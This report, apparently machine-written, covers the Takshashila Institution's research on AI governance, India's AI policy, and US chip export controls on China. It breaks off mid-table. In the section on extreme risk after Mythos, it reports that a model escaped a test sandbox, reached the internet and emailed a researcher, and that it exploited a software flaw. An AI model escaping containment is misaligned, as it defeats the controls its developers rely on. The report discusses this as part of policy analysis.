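# The Takshashila Institution on AI governance, chips and India's place between the United States and China

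## What the Takshashila Institution is and how it works

The Takshashila Institution is a think tank and school of public policy in Bengaluru, the centre of India's technology industry. Its researchers work on defence, economics, biology, space and foreign policy, and one of its teams studies AI, semiconductors and the competition between the United States and China. The entry *Takshashila Institution* in On Think Tanks' directory of policy research bodies lists 45 staff in 2025, about the average for Indian think tanks and half the global average. The directory classes it as a "boundary" organisation, meaning it has only some features of a think tank, presumably because it does so much teaching.

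The Takshashila Institution grew out of Indian National Interest, a group of Indians who blogged about foreign affairs and policy in the 2000s, often under pseudonyms and alongside their day jobs. In April 2007 they started an online magazine, *Pragati*. According to the institution's *Milestones*, they thought that India had no reputable publication with a global outlook and that vested interests monopolised its policy debate. Over lunch in Singapore in 2008, Nitin Pai, Anand Sampath and a colleague concluded that the country also needed a school of public policy. Pai, Sampath, the financier Narayan Ramachandran and four others then founded Takshashila, naming it after an ancient seat of learning. The institution usually gives its founding date as 2010, though *Milestones* gives mid-2009. The founders first imagined a network without an office, but later chose Bengaluru narrowly over Goa.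 Pai has argued that distance from Delhi, the seat of government, is important to the work.

Takshashila discloses little about its funding. The philanthropist Rohini Nilekani made a grant that helped it start, and Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies' *The Takshashila Institution* still lists it as a current grantee, without an amount. The Infosys Foundation, the charitable arm of the Indian software company, supports its library, according to a profile on a donations platform, Give's *The Takshashila Institution*. Takshashila also sells executive programmes to companies, the first of them to the Tata Group. Its appeal to former students, *Pay It Forward*, says that tuition does not cover the full cost of teaching and asks alumni to give every year for five years. It also says that the institution does not take positions that attract partisan funding or tailor research to a donor's preferences.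 The appeal names no donors and gives no sums, so it does not show how far the budget depends on one philanthropist or on firms with a stake in technology policy.

Takshashila calls itself non-partisan. Forbes India's *Outstanding Philanthropist* (2013) called it "right-wing" and paired it with a left-leaning journal to show how widely Nilekani spread her donations. On economics, the label is partly accurate. Pai writes on a personal page, *Where I overstate my case*, that individual liberty, free markets and reason offer the best prescription for a just society. The founders listed open markets and a plural, tolerant society among their values. The AI researchers lean the same way, advocating competitive markets and giving priority to open technologies.

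### The national-interest approach

The High-Tech Geopolitics Programme is the Takshashila team most relevant to this report. It studies AI, semiconductors, critical minerals, open technology and advanced computing "from an Indian national interest perspective", according to Takshashila Institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme*. Its researchers judge a technology policy by what it does for India's prosperity, security and freedom of choice. The code of conduct in Takshashila Institution's *Welcome to Takshashila* also commits everyone associated with the institution to "put India's national interest first".

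The most advanced AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and politicians in Washington argue over whether selling the best ones to China would strengthen the Chinese military or shrink America's lead. The programme published a paper on this question, *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China? An Indian Perspective*. An Indian analyst could accept every American premise and still reach a different answer, because the aim is to make India safer and better supplied, not to protect America's lead for its own sake. A rule that holds China back could also leave Washington deciding how many chips India may buy.

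The approach specifies what an analyst should consider, but not how much weight each consideration should get. Prosperity, security and freedom of choice often conflict. For example, the cheapest AI model may come from a country that India distrusts. Two people who both put the national interest first can therefore disagree about nearly everything else. The approach also offers little guidance on harm to people outside India, unless that harm also affects India.

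The researchers divide AI into four stages, which are data, compute, models and applications, to find where India is strong and where others could put pressure on it. They call these stages the AI value chain, though their earlier papers say "AI supply chain". Compute means the chips, data centres and cloud services used to train and run AI models. For example, a bank in Mumbai might offer its customers a chatbot, which is an application. The chatbot depends on a model, which a company trained on a large body of data using compute it owned or rented. The bank may be Indian while the model is American, the chips come from Taiwan and the data come from around the world. A policy that helps at one stage may do nothing at another, so the question of whether India is good at AI is too broad for this kind of work.

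At the model stage, access depends largely on who holds the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters and sells access over the internet, so the developer or its government can end that access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the parameters. The developer may still keep the training data and code private, in which case users can run and adapt the model but not rebuild it from scratch. For a country that imports most of its AI, a model already on domestic machines is much harder to take away.

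A few people write most of the work on these subjects. Pai, who directs the institution, has researched the Indo-Pacific, defence economics and the politics of "radically networked societies", according to the Indian School of Business profile *Nitin Pai*. Pranay Kotasthane, the deputy director, chairs the High-Tech Geopolitics Programme and specialises in semiconductors. He and Abhiram Manchi wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, a book on chip geopolitics. Bharath Reddy spent 12 years as a telecommunications engineer, building software for 4G base stations, before he turned to AI governance, open-source technology and telecoms, according to Takshashila Institution's *Bharath Reddy*. Rijesh Panicker's interests are quantum and open-source technologies, according to Takshashila Institution's *Meet the NAST Fellows for 2025-2026 Cohort*. In September 2026 he and Reddy published a paper on how India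 could speed up the spread of AI through its economy.

Arindam Goswami covers the widest range of topics in the group. Takshashila Institution's *Artificial Intelligence* lists his publications on the AI investment cycle, India's shortage of memory chips and Chinese export curbs, all from the second half of 2026. Manoj Kewalramani is outside the programme and chairs the geostrategy team. He studies Chinese politics, foreign policy and approaches to new technologies, which is relevant to the others' work whenever an argument depends on what Beijing is likely to do.

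### Courses and fellows

Takshashila has more than 10,000 alumni, according to Takshashila Institution's *Policy School*. Its main course is the 12-week Graduate Certificate in Public Policy, which has three specialisations, including Technology and Policy. The technology specialisation is for technologists, lawyers, civil society workers and policymakers, and applicants need an undergraduate degree in any field. Classes are online on Saturdays, and the course takes seven to ten hours a week. Students spend five weeks on policy analysis, economic reasoning and writing, with a unit on the *Arthashastra*, the ancient Indian treatise on statecraft, according to Takshashila Institution's *Graduate Certificate in Public Policy*. They then spend seven weeks on technology, studying the politics of AI, ethics, high-tech geopolitics and the economics of information goods, including why digital markets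 tend to concentrate around a few firms. The fee in 2026 was ₹42,000 plus tax.

Near the end of the course, students meet for three days outside Bengaluru to work on a single policy problem. In late 2024, *Takshashila Hosts Policy Simulation Exercise for the GCPP Cohort of September 2024* reported more than 70 participants, who had to work out how India could attract Chinese investment despite difficult relations between the two countries. The first class had 25 students. An online conference in February 2026 drew more than 250 people, including faculty and guest speakers, according to *GCPP Academic Conference*. These figures are for the whole certificate, not just its technology students. The institution has deliberately never sought government accreditation, and in *Common questions* it advises applicants to treat the certificate as a way to think better and meet people, not as a qualification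 for career advancement.

The shorter *Politics and Policy of AI* course has no fixed length. It ran for four weeks in autumn 2025, the AI team lists it as six weeks, and the 2027 calendar in Takshashila Institution's *Expert Capsule Courses* lists it as five, at ₹16,000 plus tax. It requires no technical background and is aimed at engineers, officials, researchers and journalists. The syllabus in Takshashila Institution's *Politics and Policy of AI* starts with how machine-learning systems find patterns in data and how they fail. It then covers jobs and inequality, copyright, market power, the contest between the United States and China, and how governments and companies are trying to govern AI. One of its stated questions is whether AI is a general-purpose technology or could lead to superintelligence and shift the global balance of power.

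The postgraduate programme is far smaller and more demanding. Most of its students have jobs. Over 48 weeks they take courses in economics, public finance, statistics and international relations, attend three workshops in different cities and complete a supervised research project. The Takshashila Institution's *Post Graduate Programme in Public Policy* lists 17 scholars in 2023–24, 20 the next year and 32 in 2025–26. The fee for the next class is ₹195,000 plus tax.

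Takshashila runs a research fellowship with tracks on technology, China and Pakistan. Fellows must be Indian nationals living in India. They give about eight hours a week for a year, work with a mentor, and produce at least one substantial paper as well as a public piece every few weeks. Unusually, fellows pay ₹45,000 each to take part, and the best in each track wins ₹100,000, according to Takshashila Institution's *Network for Advanced Study Fellowship*. Takshashila reviews everything they publish during the year. It has also made the scheme smaller. The 2026–27 intake allows six fellows per track, whereas a conference in early 2026 brought together 53 fellows across four tracks, according to Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Network for Advanced Studies Conference 2026* (2026). The technology fellows' discussions at that conference kept returning to how India can build strategic autonomy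 in technology while the great powers divide the world. Earlier fellows had written on subjects such as AI adoption and governance by the Indian state.

### Publications and the use of AI

Takshashila publishes its research in several forms. Discussion documents are long papers that set out a full argument. They include *A Pathway to AI Governance*, the yearly *State of AI Governance* reports, and work on semiconductors and on AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to decide which AI it uses and on what terms. Policy advisories are shorter and respond to a particular government proposal. Reddy wrote two in 2026, one on a working paper about generative AI and copyright and one on draft rules for AI in the courts.

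For a wider public, Takshashila produces *Technopolitik*, a newsletter on technology and international relations, and *All Things Policy*, a weekday podcast by its researchers. The researchers also write often for newspapers. In September and October 2026, Reddy, Kotasthane and Goswami had columns on AI in The Hindu, The Indian Express and the Times of India. It is hard to say how much of this work influences policy. *Milestones* notes that the government liberalised the space sector a few months after Takshashila published a paper calling for reform, but the timing does not show that the paper caused the change.

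Takshashila's papers carry a notice when their authors have used AI. The institution's current *Statement on the Use of AI* (2026) requires disclosure of all such use in papers, podcasts and teaching material. Authors remain responsible for every claim, must check any source that an AI tool finds, and may not let the tool replace their own analysis. The suggested notices are one sentence long, for instance that AI supported the analysis in a paper, so readers can't tell exactly what the tool did. The statement recommends that researchers keep a record of their prompts, which could settle a dispute about how they used AI, but they don't have to keep or publish one.

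### The Indian setting

Much of this work responds to two government initiatives. The first is the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of about $1.2 billion over five years for compute, models, data and skills. By February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the Mission had brought more than 38,000 GPUs into a shared facility that rents them out at subsidised prices, with a target of 100,000. Its data platform, AIKosh, held more than 9,500 datasets and 273 models for particular sectors. Government skills schemes were supporting 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. These figures measure what the state has supplied but not what anyone has done with it, a complaint Goswami made in an October 2026 column titled "India should stop counting its AI chips and start asking for results".

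The second is the set of AI Governance Guidelines that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued in November 2025. They rest on seven principles, or *sutras*: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness, accountability, understandability, and safety with resilience and sustainability. The drafting committee found that existing laws, including those on information technology, data protection and consumer rights, can deal with many of the risks. It therefore proposed voluntary standards and audits, with targeted amendments where the law has gaps and new laws only in the longer term. It also proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries, an expert committee to advise that group, and more resources for an AI Safety Institute to do research and develop tests. A few of the recommended measures would be mandatory, including human oversight in sensitive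 sectors and channels for complaints. But the Press Information Bureau concedes that the current voluntary frameworks have no legal force, and that it is still unclear how liability should be divided among an AI system's developer, the business that deploys it and its user.

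## A framework for governing AI and a yearly test of its predictions

Takshashila published its framework for AI policy in November 2023 and revised it in June 2024. At the time, international discussion of AI governance was mostly about ethics and safety. In *A Pathway to AI Governance*, Reddy, Pai and colleagues (2024) treat AI mainly as an industry. They ask how a government can shape the AI market so that India benefits, and they name five values to guide it.

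Human flourishing means better public services, and AI that helps workers do more instead of replacing them. Democracy requires protection against surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions. A stable global order largely concerns India's own position. India needs varied suppliers for the building blocks of AI, and no adversary should gain too great a military lead. Competition matters at every stage of the value chain. Planetary sustainability covers the electricity and water that data centres use.

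The authors then propose measures for each stage of the value chain. For data, they want a marketplace in which people control their own information, along with public datasets that represent Indians. Health applications, for example, often rely on American or British data that may not suit Indian patients. For compute, they want competition between cloud providers, plus some sovereign capacity for military and government use. For models, they want the government to give regular grants to open-source AI projects, including foreign ones. For applications, they recommend closer scrutiny where the stakes are higher, along the lines of a voluntary risk guide from the American standards agency NIST. They expect the market to meet most needs at this fourth stage if the first three are competitive.

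The authors are less sure about compute. A government that buys GPUs for start-ups may find that competitors abroad soon have faster ones. The government also remains dependent on Nvidia, because so much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's own programming platform. The authors think India's social problems call for small, specialised models, which need only modest compute. They accept that this would change if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, brought a clear geopolitical advantage. They also point out that India had no reliable measure of its existing compute, which makes any target hard to justify.

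### A marketplace for personal data

Large platforms collect personal data in exchange for free services and keep it to themselves, which gives them an advantage in building AI. Reddy and colleagues start from the principle that data belongs to the person who generates it. Their example is the Account Aggregator framework, an Indian system for sharing financial records with the customer's consent. The framework implements a government design called the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA).

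Suppose a shopkeeper has accounts at two banks and wants a loan from another lender. The shopkeeper tells an intermediary which records the lender may see and for what purpose. The intermediary passes them on, and the lender can run its credit model on more complete data than either bank has. Rival lenders can compete for the shopkeeper in the same way. The authors would extend this to other kinds of data, such as fitness tracker readings that someone wants to send to a doctor. They also want a record of where each dataset came from and which models used it. Some data describes many people at once, such as the taxi trips that New York makes Uber and Lyft disclose, and the authors suggest that communities could own such data collectively.

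The authors concede in a single sentence that DEPA suits inference, meaning the use of a finished model on someone's data, but not training. This is a large gap, because one of their main complaints is that platforms have better training data, an advantage they expect to grow as public sources of good text run out. Companies could also carry on with their existing data practices. The marketplace might therefore help a new lender compete with a bank, but it would do little to help a new model developer compete with Google. It would also let firms combine a person's telecom, streaming and other records into one profile, which is awkward because the authors elsewhere worry about surveillance.

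### Advice on copyright and the courts

Reddy's two policy advisories of 2026 apply these ideas. In early 2026 a government committee was consulting on a mandatory licence for the use of copyrighted work in AI training. Takshashila's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026) opposes the licence. Under its alternative, developers could use publicly accessible material unless the owner opted out, and would negotiate commercial licences for proprietary datasets. Takshashila's researchers added in a Deccan Herald column, *AI and copyright*, that the committee appeared to include neither copyright holders nor AI developers. The position follows from the framework, which had warned that expensive licences would favour companies with large datasets of their own and could create powerful middlemen who underpay creators. An opt-out also has a drawback, because creators who fail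 to use it get nothing.

The advisory on courts is more detailed. It responds to Supreme Court of India's *Seeking views/suggestions of all stakeholders and the general public* (2026), in which the court's AI committee invited comments in June 2026 on draft rules for judges and court staff. The draft would let courts use AI for translation, transcription and legal research, but not to decide cases or to score how risky a person is. In the advisory, Takshashila Institution's *Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), Reddy welcomes the draft's presumption in favour of adopting AI, given the courts' backlog, and recommends five amendments.

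One amendment concerns generative AI. The draft treats all its uses alike, but Reddy would match the checking to the risk. A made-up precedent can corrupt a judgment, so someone must verify every citation. Checking each line of a transcript of a routine notice would take more work than it is worth. Another amendment concerns human oversight. The draft requires a human to be involved, but a judicial officer with hundreds of AI summaries to review may simply approve them. Reddy therefore wants systems to display their uncertainty and record how often officers overrule them, and wants someone to find out why if an officer never does.

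Reddy would also allow security-cleared outsiders to audit the systems, where the draft permits only in-house audits. Courts would test whether each system's results differ by caste, religion, sex, disability and other categories, and a named official would certify that any remaining disparity was acceptable. Vendors could keep ownership of general models that they adapt for court use, because capable companies might otherwise not bid. Reddy gives no figure for an acceptable disparity, which leaves the hardest decision to the courts. His response was one submission to a public consultation and does not show that he influenced the final rules.

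### Market power before extreme risk

Reddy and colleagues regard market concentration as the most immediate danger from AI. Google makes chips, holds vast amounts of data, trains models and uses them in its own applications. Cloud companies rent compute to start-ups while competing with them, and can charge customers high fees to move their data elsewhere. Most Indian AI companies build applications on foreign models and foreign clouds, so concentration in either market could hurt them.

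The authors treat existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad, as speculative. They accuse Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of hyping it. They also criticise the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Following *AI Snake Oil*, they argue that the letter exaggerated hypothetical dangers and that the real ones were reliance on inaccurate tools, the concentration of power and near-term security risks. They note that executives at Microsoft and OpenAI were asking for licences for the most powerful systems, which could protect companies that already had a lead.

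This is a good argument against a badly designed licence, but it does little to show that the risk isn't real. A company can profit from a true warning, and many of the more than 1,000 people who supported the letter had no AI business to protect. A better reason for an Indian government to put market power first is that it can regulate cloud contracts in India but has little say over how an American company trains its models.

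### Scoring four governments

Takshashila's yearly reports compare what governments have done on AI. *State of AI Governance, 2024* (Reddy, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) scored the United States, the European Union, China and India from 0 to 10 on five criteria: transparency and accountability, promotion of innovation, geopolitical considerations, societal wellbeing, and the state's capacity to govern. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) kept the same design. In both editions the authors assign the scores themselves, explain their reasons and admit "some subjectivity". They define the criteria but not what separates a 4 from a 7, so another team could accept all their reasons and still produce different scores. The first edition also scored eight companies. The second dropped those scores because the companies' approaches differ too much to measure, a problem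 that surely affects governments too.

Competition, the main concern of the 2024 framework, is not one of the five criteria. It appears only under innovation, which covers restrictions on entering the market. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores which government is doing most about the danger Takshashila had ranked highest.

The 2025 edition concludes that "every major power chose innovation over accountability", which is too sweeping given its own evidence. In support, it reports that the Trump administration revoked requirements for developers to disclose large training runs and began to challenge state AI laws. The EU proposed to simplify its AI Act under pressure from companies and some member states. China pushed AI into schools, factories and government offices, and India relied on self-regulation. But the edition also reports that the EU still had the most comprehensive transparency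 rules, that China raised penalties under its cybersecurity law, and that at least 27 American states passed more than 70 AI laws in 2025.

According to the first edition, India had few AI rules outside finance and health, and it was doubtful whether draft plans for a national oversight body would be carried out. A year later, Goswami and colleagues found that the government had made labels compulsory for AI-generated content, offered data centres 20-year tax holidays and started to set up the bodies proposed in its guidelines. But it had set aside no dedicated money for enforcement. In June 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, indicated that India might change its stated approach to governing AI, according to Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

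### How the predictions fared

The first edition ended with 11 predictions for 2025, each with a confidence level. In the second edition, Goswami and colleagues graded six of them right, four partly right and one wrong.

| Confidence | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The authors predicted more accurately when they were less confident. Eleven predictions are too few to establish that their confidence is a poor guide, and nobody can score them precisely without numerical probabilities. Still, the authors gave high confidence to a larger share of their predictions for 2026, nine of 15, compared with five of 11 the year before.

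Some of the grading is generous. Reddy and colleagues predicted in April 2025 that federal rules on AI safety and bias would become defunct or much weaker, and later cited Trump's revocation of President Biden's executive order on AI as partial evidence. But Trump had already revoked the order in January, as the edition containing the prediction reported.

The prediction that clearly failed was about India. The authors were highly confident that companies would underuse the IndiaAI Mission's compute, because few would qualify for the subsidy and the application process would deter others. Instead, the scheme grew to 38,000 GPUs, and the government allocated more than ₹1,200 crore (12 billion rupees) of compute to over 300 users, mostly to train Indian models. That is about a quarter of the five-year compute budget. Not all allocated compute is necessarily used, but the allocations show that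 the authors underestimated demand.

They were also highly confident that American chip restrictions on China would not escalate, and this time they were mostly right, but for the wrong reason. They had argued that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the newest chips less important by building good models with less compute. Restrictions did ease, but they attribute this mainly to diplomacy and trade, and they graded the prediction partly accurate. Negotiations between Washington and Beijing would have been a better guide to the next change in policy than Chinese engineering, which their reasoning had emphasized.

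Two of the high-confidence predictions for 2026 have held up. The authors expected companies and some member states to keep pressing for a weaker AI Act, and the pressure worked. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment postponing the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 had come into force. Chinese labs also still had the best open-weight models in December, as predicted. Both predictions extended trends that the authors had just described, so neither was daring.

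A bolder prediction was that financial pressure would lead some developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to relax their safeguards to win customers. But in the clearest case so far, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, withheld its new model Mythos from the public in April because of its hacking ability. Other companies may still behave as predicted. Another prediction was that few people would adopt the applications and Indian-language models that India was paying for. Goswami's October blog post "AI infrastructure development is not the same as AI diffusion", which the Takshashila Institution lists among its AI work, suggests that he saw little reason to change his mind. An outside measure of adoption would be better evidence than the forecasters' own opinion.

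### Why speed beats safety

In *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, Reddy (2026) uses a causal loop diagram to explain why policy keeps favouring speed even when the public, regulators and some governments want restraint. Arrows in the diagram show how a change in one thing raises or lowers another. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, and a balancing loop counteracts it. Reddy starts from "creative insecurity", Mark Taylor's term for what happens when foreign threats push rival groups in a country to unite behind spending on science and technology.

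In Reddy's account, this insecurity drives two reinforcing loops. He calls the domestic one the Build Race. A government that fears falling behind adopts an industrial policy, which attracts investment and produces more capable AI. Rival governments then feel less secure and do the same, which renews the first government's fear. He calls the international loop the Sinking Floor. Insecure governments refuse binding commitments, so their agreements are weak. Because nobody trusts these agreements, the governments remain insecure.

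The only balancing loop is the Lagging Brake, in which people see harm and demand oversight, and governments eventually regulate. But many harms take time to appear, and by then the industry has more money for lobbying. Capable models have also spread to thousands of businesses by then, which makes it harder for a regulator to know where to intervene. This complicates Takshashila's support for open models, which spread in this way. Reddy does not weigh the benefits of open models against this difficulty for regulators.

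Reddy's evidence for the Sinking Floor is the series of international AI summits, where he sees declarations becoming broader and commitments thinner. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same shift, from existential risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 to the real-world impact of AI in New Delhi in February 2026, but presents it as a widening of the agenda. Both descriptions could be true. Reddy also writes that the two most capable states walked away at the Paris summit in 2025. If he means the United States and China, he is mistaken. China signed the declaration, according to Reddy and colleagues in the first yearly report, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

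Reddy thinks two things could reverse the loops. A dramatic event could make people act before the harm accumulates, and he offers Mythos as an example because it led governments to consider overseeing models before their release. Better monitoring would also let governments respond faster. The diagram shows the direction of each effect but not its size, so readers can't use it to judge how large an event would need to be. Reddy did not seem to think Mythos was large enough. In September he argued in The Indian Express that the United States and China were unlikely to limit the development of more capable systems.

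### Extreme risk after Mythos

Mythos is also a test of Takshashila's early dismissal of extreme risk. In *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, Goswami, Das and Sharma (2026) report that the model found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker run code remotely. They also report that in one test it broke out of a sandbox (a sealed environment for running software safely), reached the internet and emailed a researcher. Engineers without security training could use it to find flaws and produce a working attack overnight. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

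The authors take all this seriously, although they suspect that Anthropic may have restricted access to Mythos partly as "fear-based marketing". Anthropic had shared the model with about 50 companies, none of them Indian, so that they could repair their software. The authors recommend that India press for early access. Its leverage is the roughly 2,100 offices that foreign companies run in India, many of which belong to firms with access to Mythos and depend on Indian power and telecoms. The authors also propose a small task force to track dangerous models and prepare operators of critical infrastructure, and more Indian participation in the bodies that write internet standards. In a separate article, "How India should prepare for the Mythos era", Bharath Reddy and Shobhankita Reddy argued that India could start with the models it already had, provided it trained people to decide which of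 the many reported flaws to fix first.

None of this contradicts the 2024 framework outright, since it counted near-term security risks among the real ones. But its division between real and hypothetical dangers has not held up well. The open letter it criticised had warned about malicious use, and two years after the revised framework, others at Takshashila were asking for urgent measures against such misuse. The sandbox escape is also a small example of a system getting past its developers' controls, the kind of failure that worries people concerned about extinction. It does not show that extinction is likely, but it makes such concerns harder to dismiss as hype.

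Takshashila's researchers are newly concerned about cyberattacks but have not become advocates of AI safety in general. The titles of Goswami's August column, "Govern AI where it can actually hurt you", and a Takshashila blog post, "The Non-Proliferation Trap - How AI Safety Narratives Armed the Pentagon Against Anthropic", suggest that they are still suspicious of safety arguments.

Other Indian analysts who reason from the national interest are more worried. NatStrat is a New Delhi think tank that works on strategy and security. NatStrat's *India's AI Gambit* cites the Future of Life Institute's call to hold off on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. It warns that terrorists could use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, and notes that Nobel laureates are among the scientists worried about future models. Founding Fuel's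 *India's AI Gambit*, an account of a talk on the same theme, complains that development ministries lead India's AI policy and the security establishment has little input.

NatStrat and Takshashila would also use India's leverage for different purposes. NatStrat argues that India supplies AI companies with so many customers and workers, and so much data, that it can legitimately demand responsible behaviour from them. Goswami and colleagues want to use the foreign offices in India to obtain a powerful model sooner. Access is probably easier to get because, by the logic of Reddy's loops, a government afraid of falling behind may share a tool with a partner but will resist limits on itself. Early access helps India repair its software before an attack but would be of little use against someone with an AI-designed pathogen.

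## Whether American chip controls serve India

India depends on American chips even more than on American models. Its access is subject to export controls, which ban supplying a technology to foreigners or require a license for it. The United States has controlled sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Kotasthane (2026), in *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, traces how often the policy has changed. The first rules covered chips such as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia designed weaker versions that fell below the limits, and Washington restricted those in October 2023. Nvidia then made an even weaker chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration banned its sale there in April 2025, leaving Nvidia with a $5.5 billion writedown, and allowed it again in July.

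Beijing then told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying the H20, citing possible backdoors, and in August Nvidia asked its suppliers to suspend production. In January 2026 President Trump let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200 if they paid the US government a 25% surcharge. Washington had licensed a small number of H200s by February, but it was unclear whether Chinese regulators would allow the chips into the country.

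### Kotasthane's case against the controls

In the American debate, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, wants to sell chips to China, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Kotasthane asks what allowing or restricting these sales would do for India.

The controls are based on the assumption that China needs advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to get enough compute, and needs compute to build capable AI. Kotasthane agrees that the controls have held back Chinese chipmaking. China can't buy the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so its chipmaker SMIC is stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, while Taiwan's TSMC has moved to 3 nanometres and beyond. But he argues that Chinese AI has advanced anyway, citing mainly DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi models. Chinese companies made up for weaker chips with abundant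 electricity, better algorithms and many engineers. He thinks limits on the best lithography machines might still make sense, but limits on chips do not.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek trained its models on hardware equivalent to the H800, one of the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the first limits. A US congressional committee also accused DeepSeek of using restricted chips, according to Takshashila's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*. DeepSeek therefore shows how much a good lab can do with somewhat inferior American chips, but not that it could manage without them. Kotasthane also cites Huawei's revenue of 881 billion yuan in 2025, but that figure includes sales of phones and telecoms equipment.

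The next premise is that India is what Kotasthane calls a "consumer-integrator", a country that buys chips and models and builds services on them. He borrows Huang's division of AI into energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. India is strong in applications because its IT companies have spent three decades fitting software to clients' needs. It is short of power, and its data centres have a capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of China's or America's.

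Kotasthane argues that a country like India becomes more dependent if one power supplies all its AI, because a supplier without rivals has little reason to offer reliable access on fair terms. Chinese open-weight models give India an alternative, and they run on American chips. If American chip controls crippled Chinese AI, India would lose that alternative. He concludes that India should be cautious about endorsing the controls.

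But if the controls can't stop Chinese AI, Kotasthane has to explain how their failure would hurt India. He does so with a causal loop diagram, which he generated with Anthropic's Claude. If the United States sells chips to China, Chinese developers keep building on American technology, and American chip companies earn more and spend more on research. If the United States refuses, China builds substitutes, and each success encourages further efforts. Chinese labs release open models in both cases, but American chip companies lose revenue when China builds its own chips and, in Kotasthane's view, then have less commercial reason to treat India well.

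That last step is doubtful. A company that has lost Chinese customers might work harder to please Indian ones, but Washington decides whether India may buy. The diagram also draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, where Kotasthane and Manchi called keeping an adversary dependent on your products an underrated strategy. Beijing's instructions about the H20 suggest it may be too late for this. Kotasthane himself describes China's drive for substitutes as self-sustaining. If so, more American sales could strengthen Chinese AI without keeping China dependent.

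### When denial works and when it backfires

India was the target of technology controls for decades. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami (2026) uses that history to work out when such controls succeed. For the countries imposing a control, the outcome depends on how much of the supply chain they hold and how well they cooperate.

| | Suppliers cooperate | Suppliers do not cooperate |
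|---|---|---|
| They hold most of the supply chain | Strongest barrier (nuclear technology) | Works for a time (supercomputers) |
| Many others can supply it | Leaks easily (biotechnology) | Almost no effect (encryption software) |

The effect of controls also depends on the target country. One with good scientists and other partners can recover and may end up stronger, while one with neither, such as Iraq in the 1980s, may never get the technology. In Iraq's case, intelligence operations and military force also helped to deny it the technology.

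The nuclear controls followed India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales to India. India spent decades learning to enrich uranium, produce heavy water and build reactors on its own, and in 2008 the United States agreed to civilian nuclear trade. The Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987 restricted exports of rocket technology. India's space agency developed its own launchers with selective help from Russia, and now sells cheap satellite launches to foreign customers.

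The supercomputer case is less encouraging. Goswami dates the main American restrictions to India's nuclear tests of 1998, but India began its National Supercomputing Mission only in 2015. It has since installed 37 machines, with about half their content made in India. One of the leading machines ranked 75th in the world. Goswami concedes that India still has a long way to go.

He concludes that denying a country technology tends to backfire when the controls cover too many technologies, when the technology changes quickly or when the target can do its own research. He recommends narrow, regularly reviewed controls, limited to five to seven years against capable countries. He expects China to struggle severely with chipmaking for three to five years, then to make chips good enough for most civilian and military uses by 2030. Controls on AI itself would probably leak faster because algorithms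 and software are easy to copy. Abhivardhan (2026) likewise separates the contest over chips from the one over AI. The chip supply chain has real chokepoints, stages with so few suppliers that they or their governments can cut others off, while in AI, data and cloud services still connect the rivals.

Goswami's cases show that denial rarely lasts forever, but a control can succeed without being permanent. One that delays a rival's programme by decades gives the country that imposed it much of what it wanted. Even the two or three years that Kotasthane thinks the United States may have gained in chipmaking could be valuable if AI soon transforms weapons or speeds up AI research. He rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons and sees AI as a general-purpose technology in which competitors soon catch up. The argument depends more on how quickly AI advances and how much it matters militarily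 than on the Indian history.

China has chokepoints too. It produces about 60% of the world's gallium and 80% of its germanium, both used in semiconductors, and has restricted exports of them. But using a chokepoint encourages other countries to become less dependent on it. After China limited rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan reduced its dependence within five years, according to Goswami. Reddy and Kotasthane wrote about chokepoints again in October 2026, in "Narratives and Chokepoints in AI Geopolitics".

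### Would India have been held to 50,000 chips?

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office in January 2025, would have limited India's own chip purchases. It divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy at all. India was among the many countries in the middle tier, whose purchases were capped. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the caps were meant to leave fewer surplus chips that might reach China.

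Each country in the middle tier had a default allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance", according to Mayer Brown (2025), an international law firm. This measure reflects a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 chip counts as 15,800 units, so the allocation was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Newspapers and officials often treated that number as India's limit, but Sahu and Rao (2025) showed in a Takshashila article that there were other routes to obtaining chips.

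| Route | Limit in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
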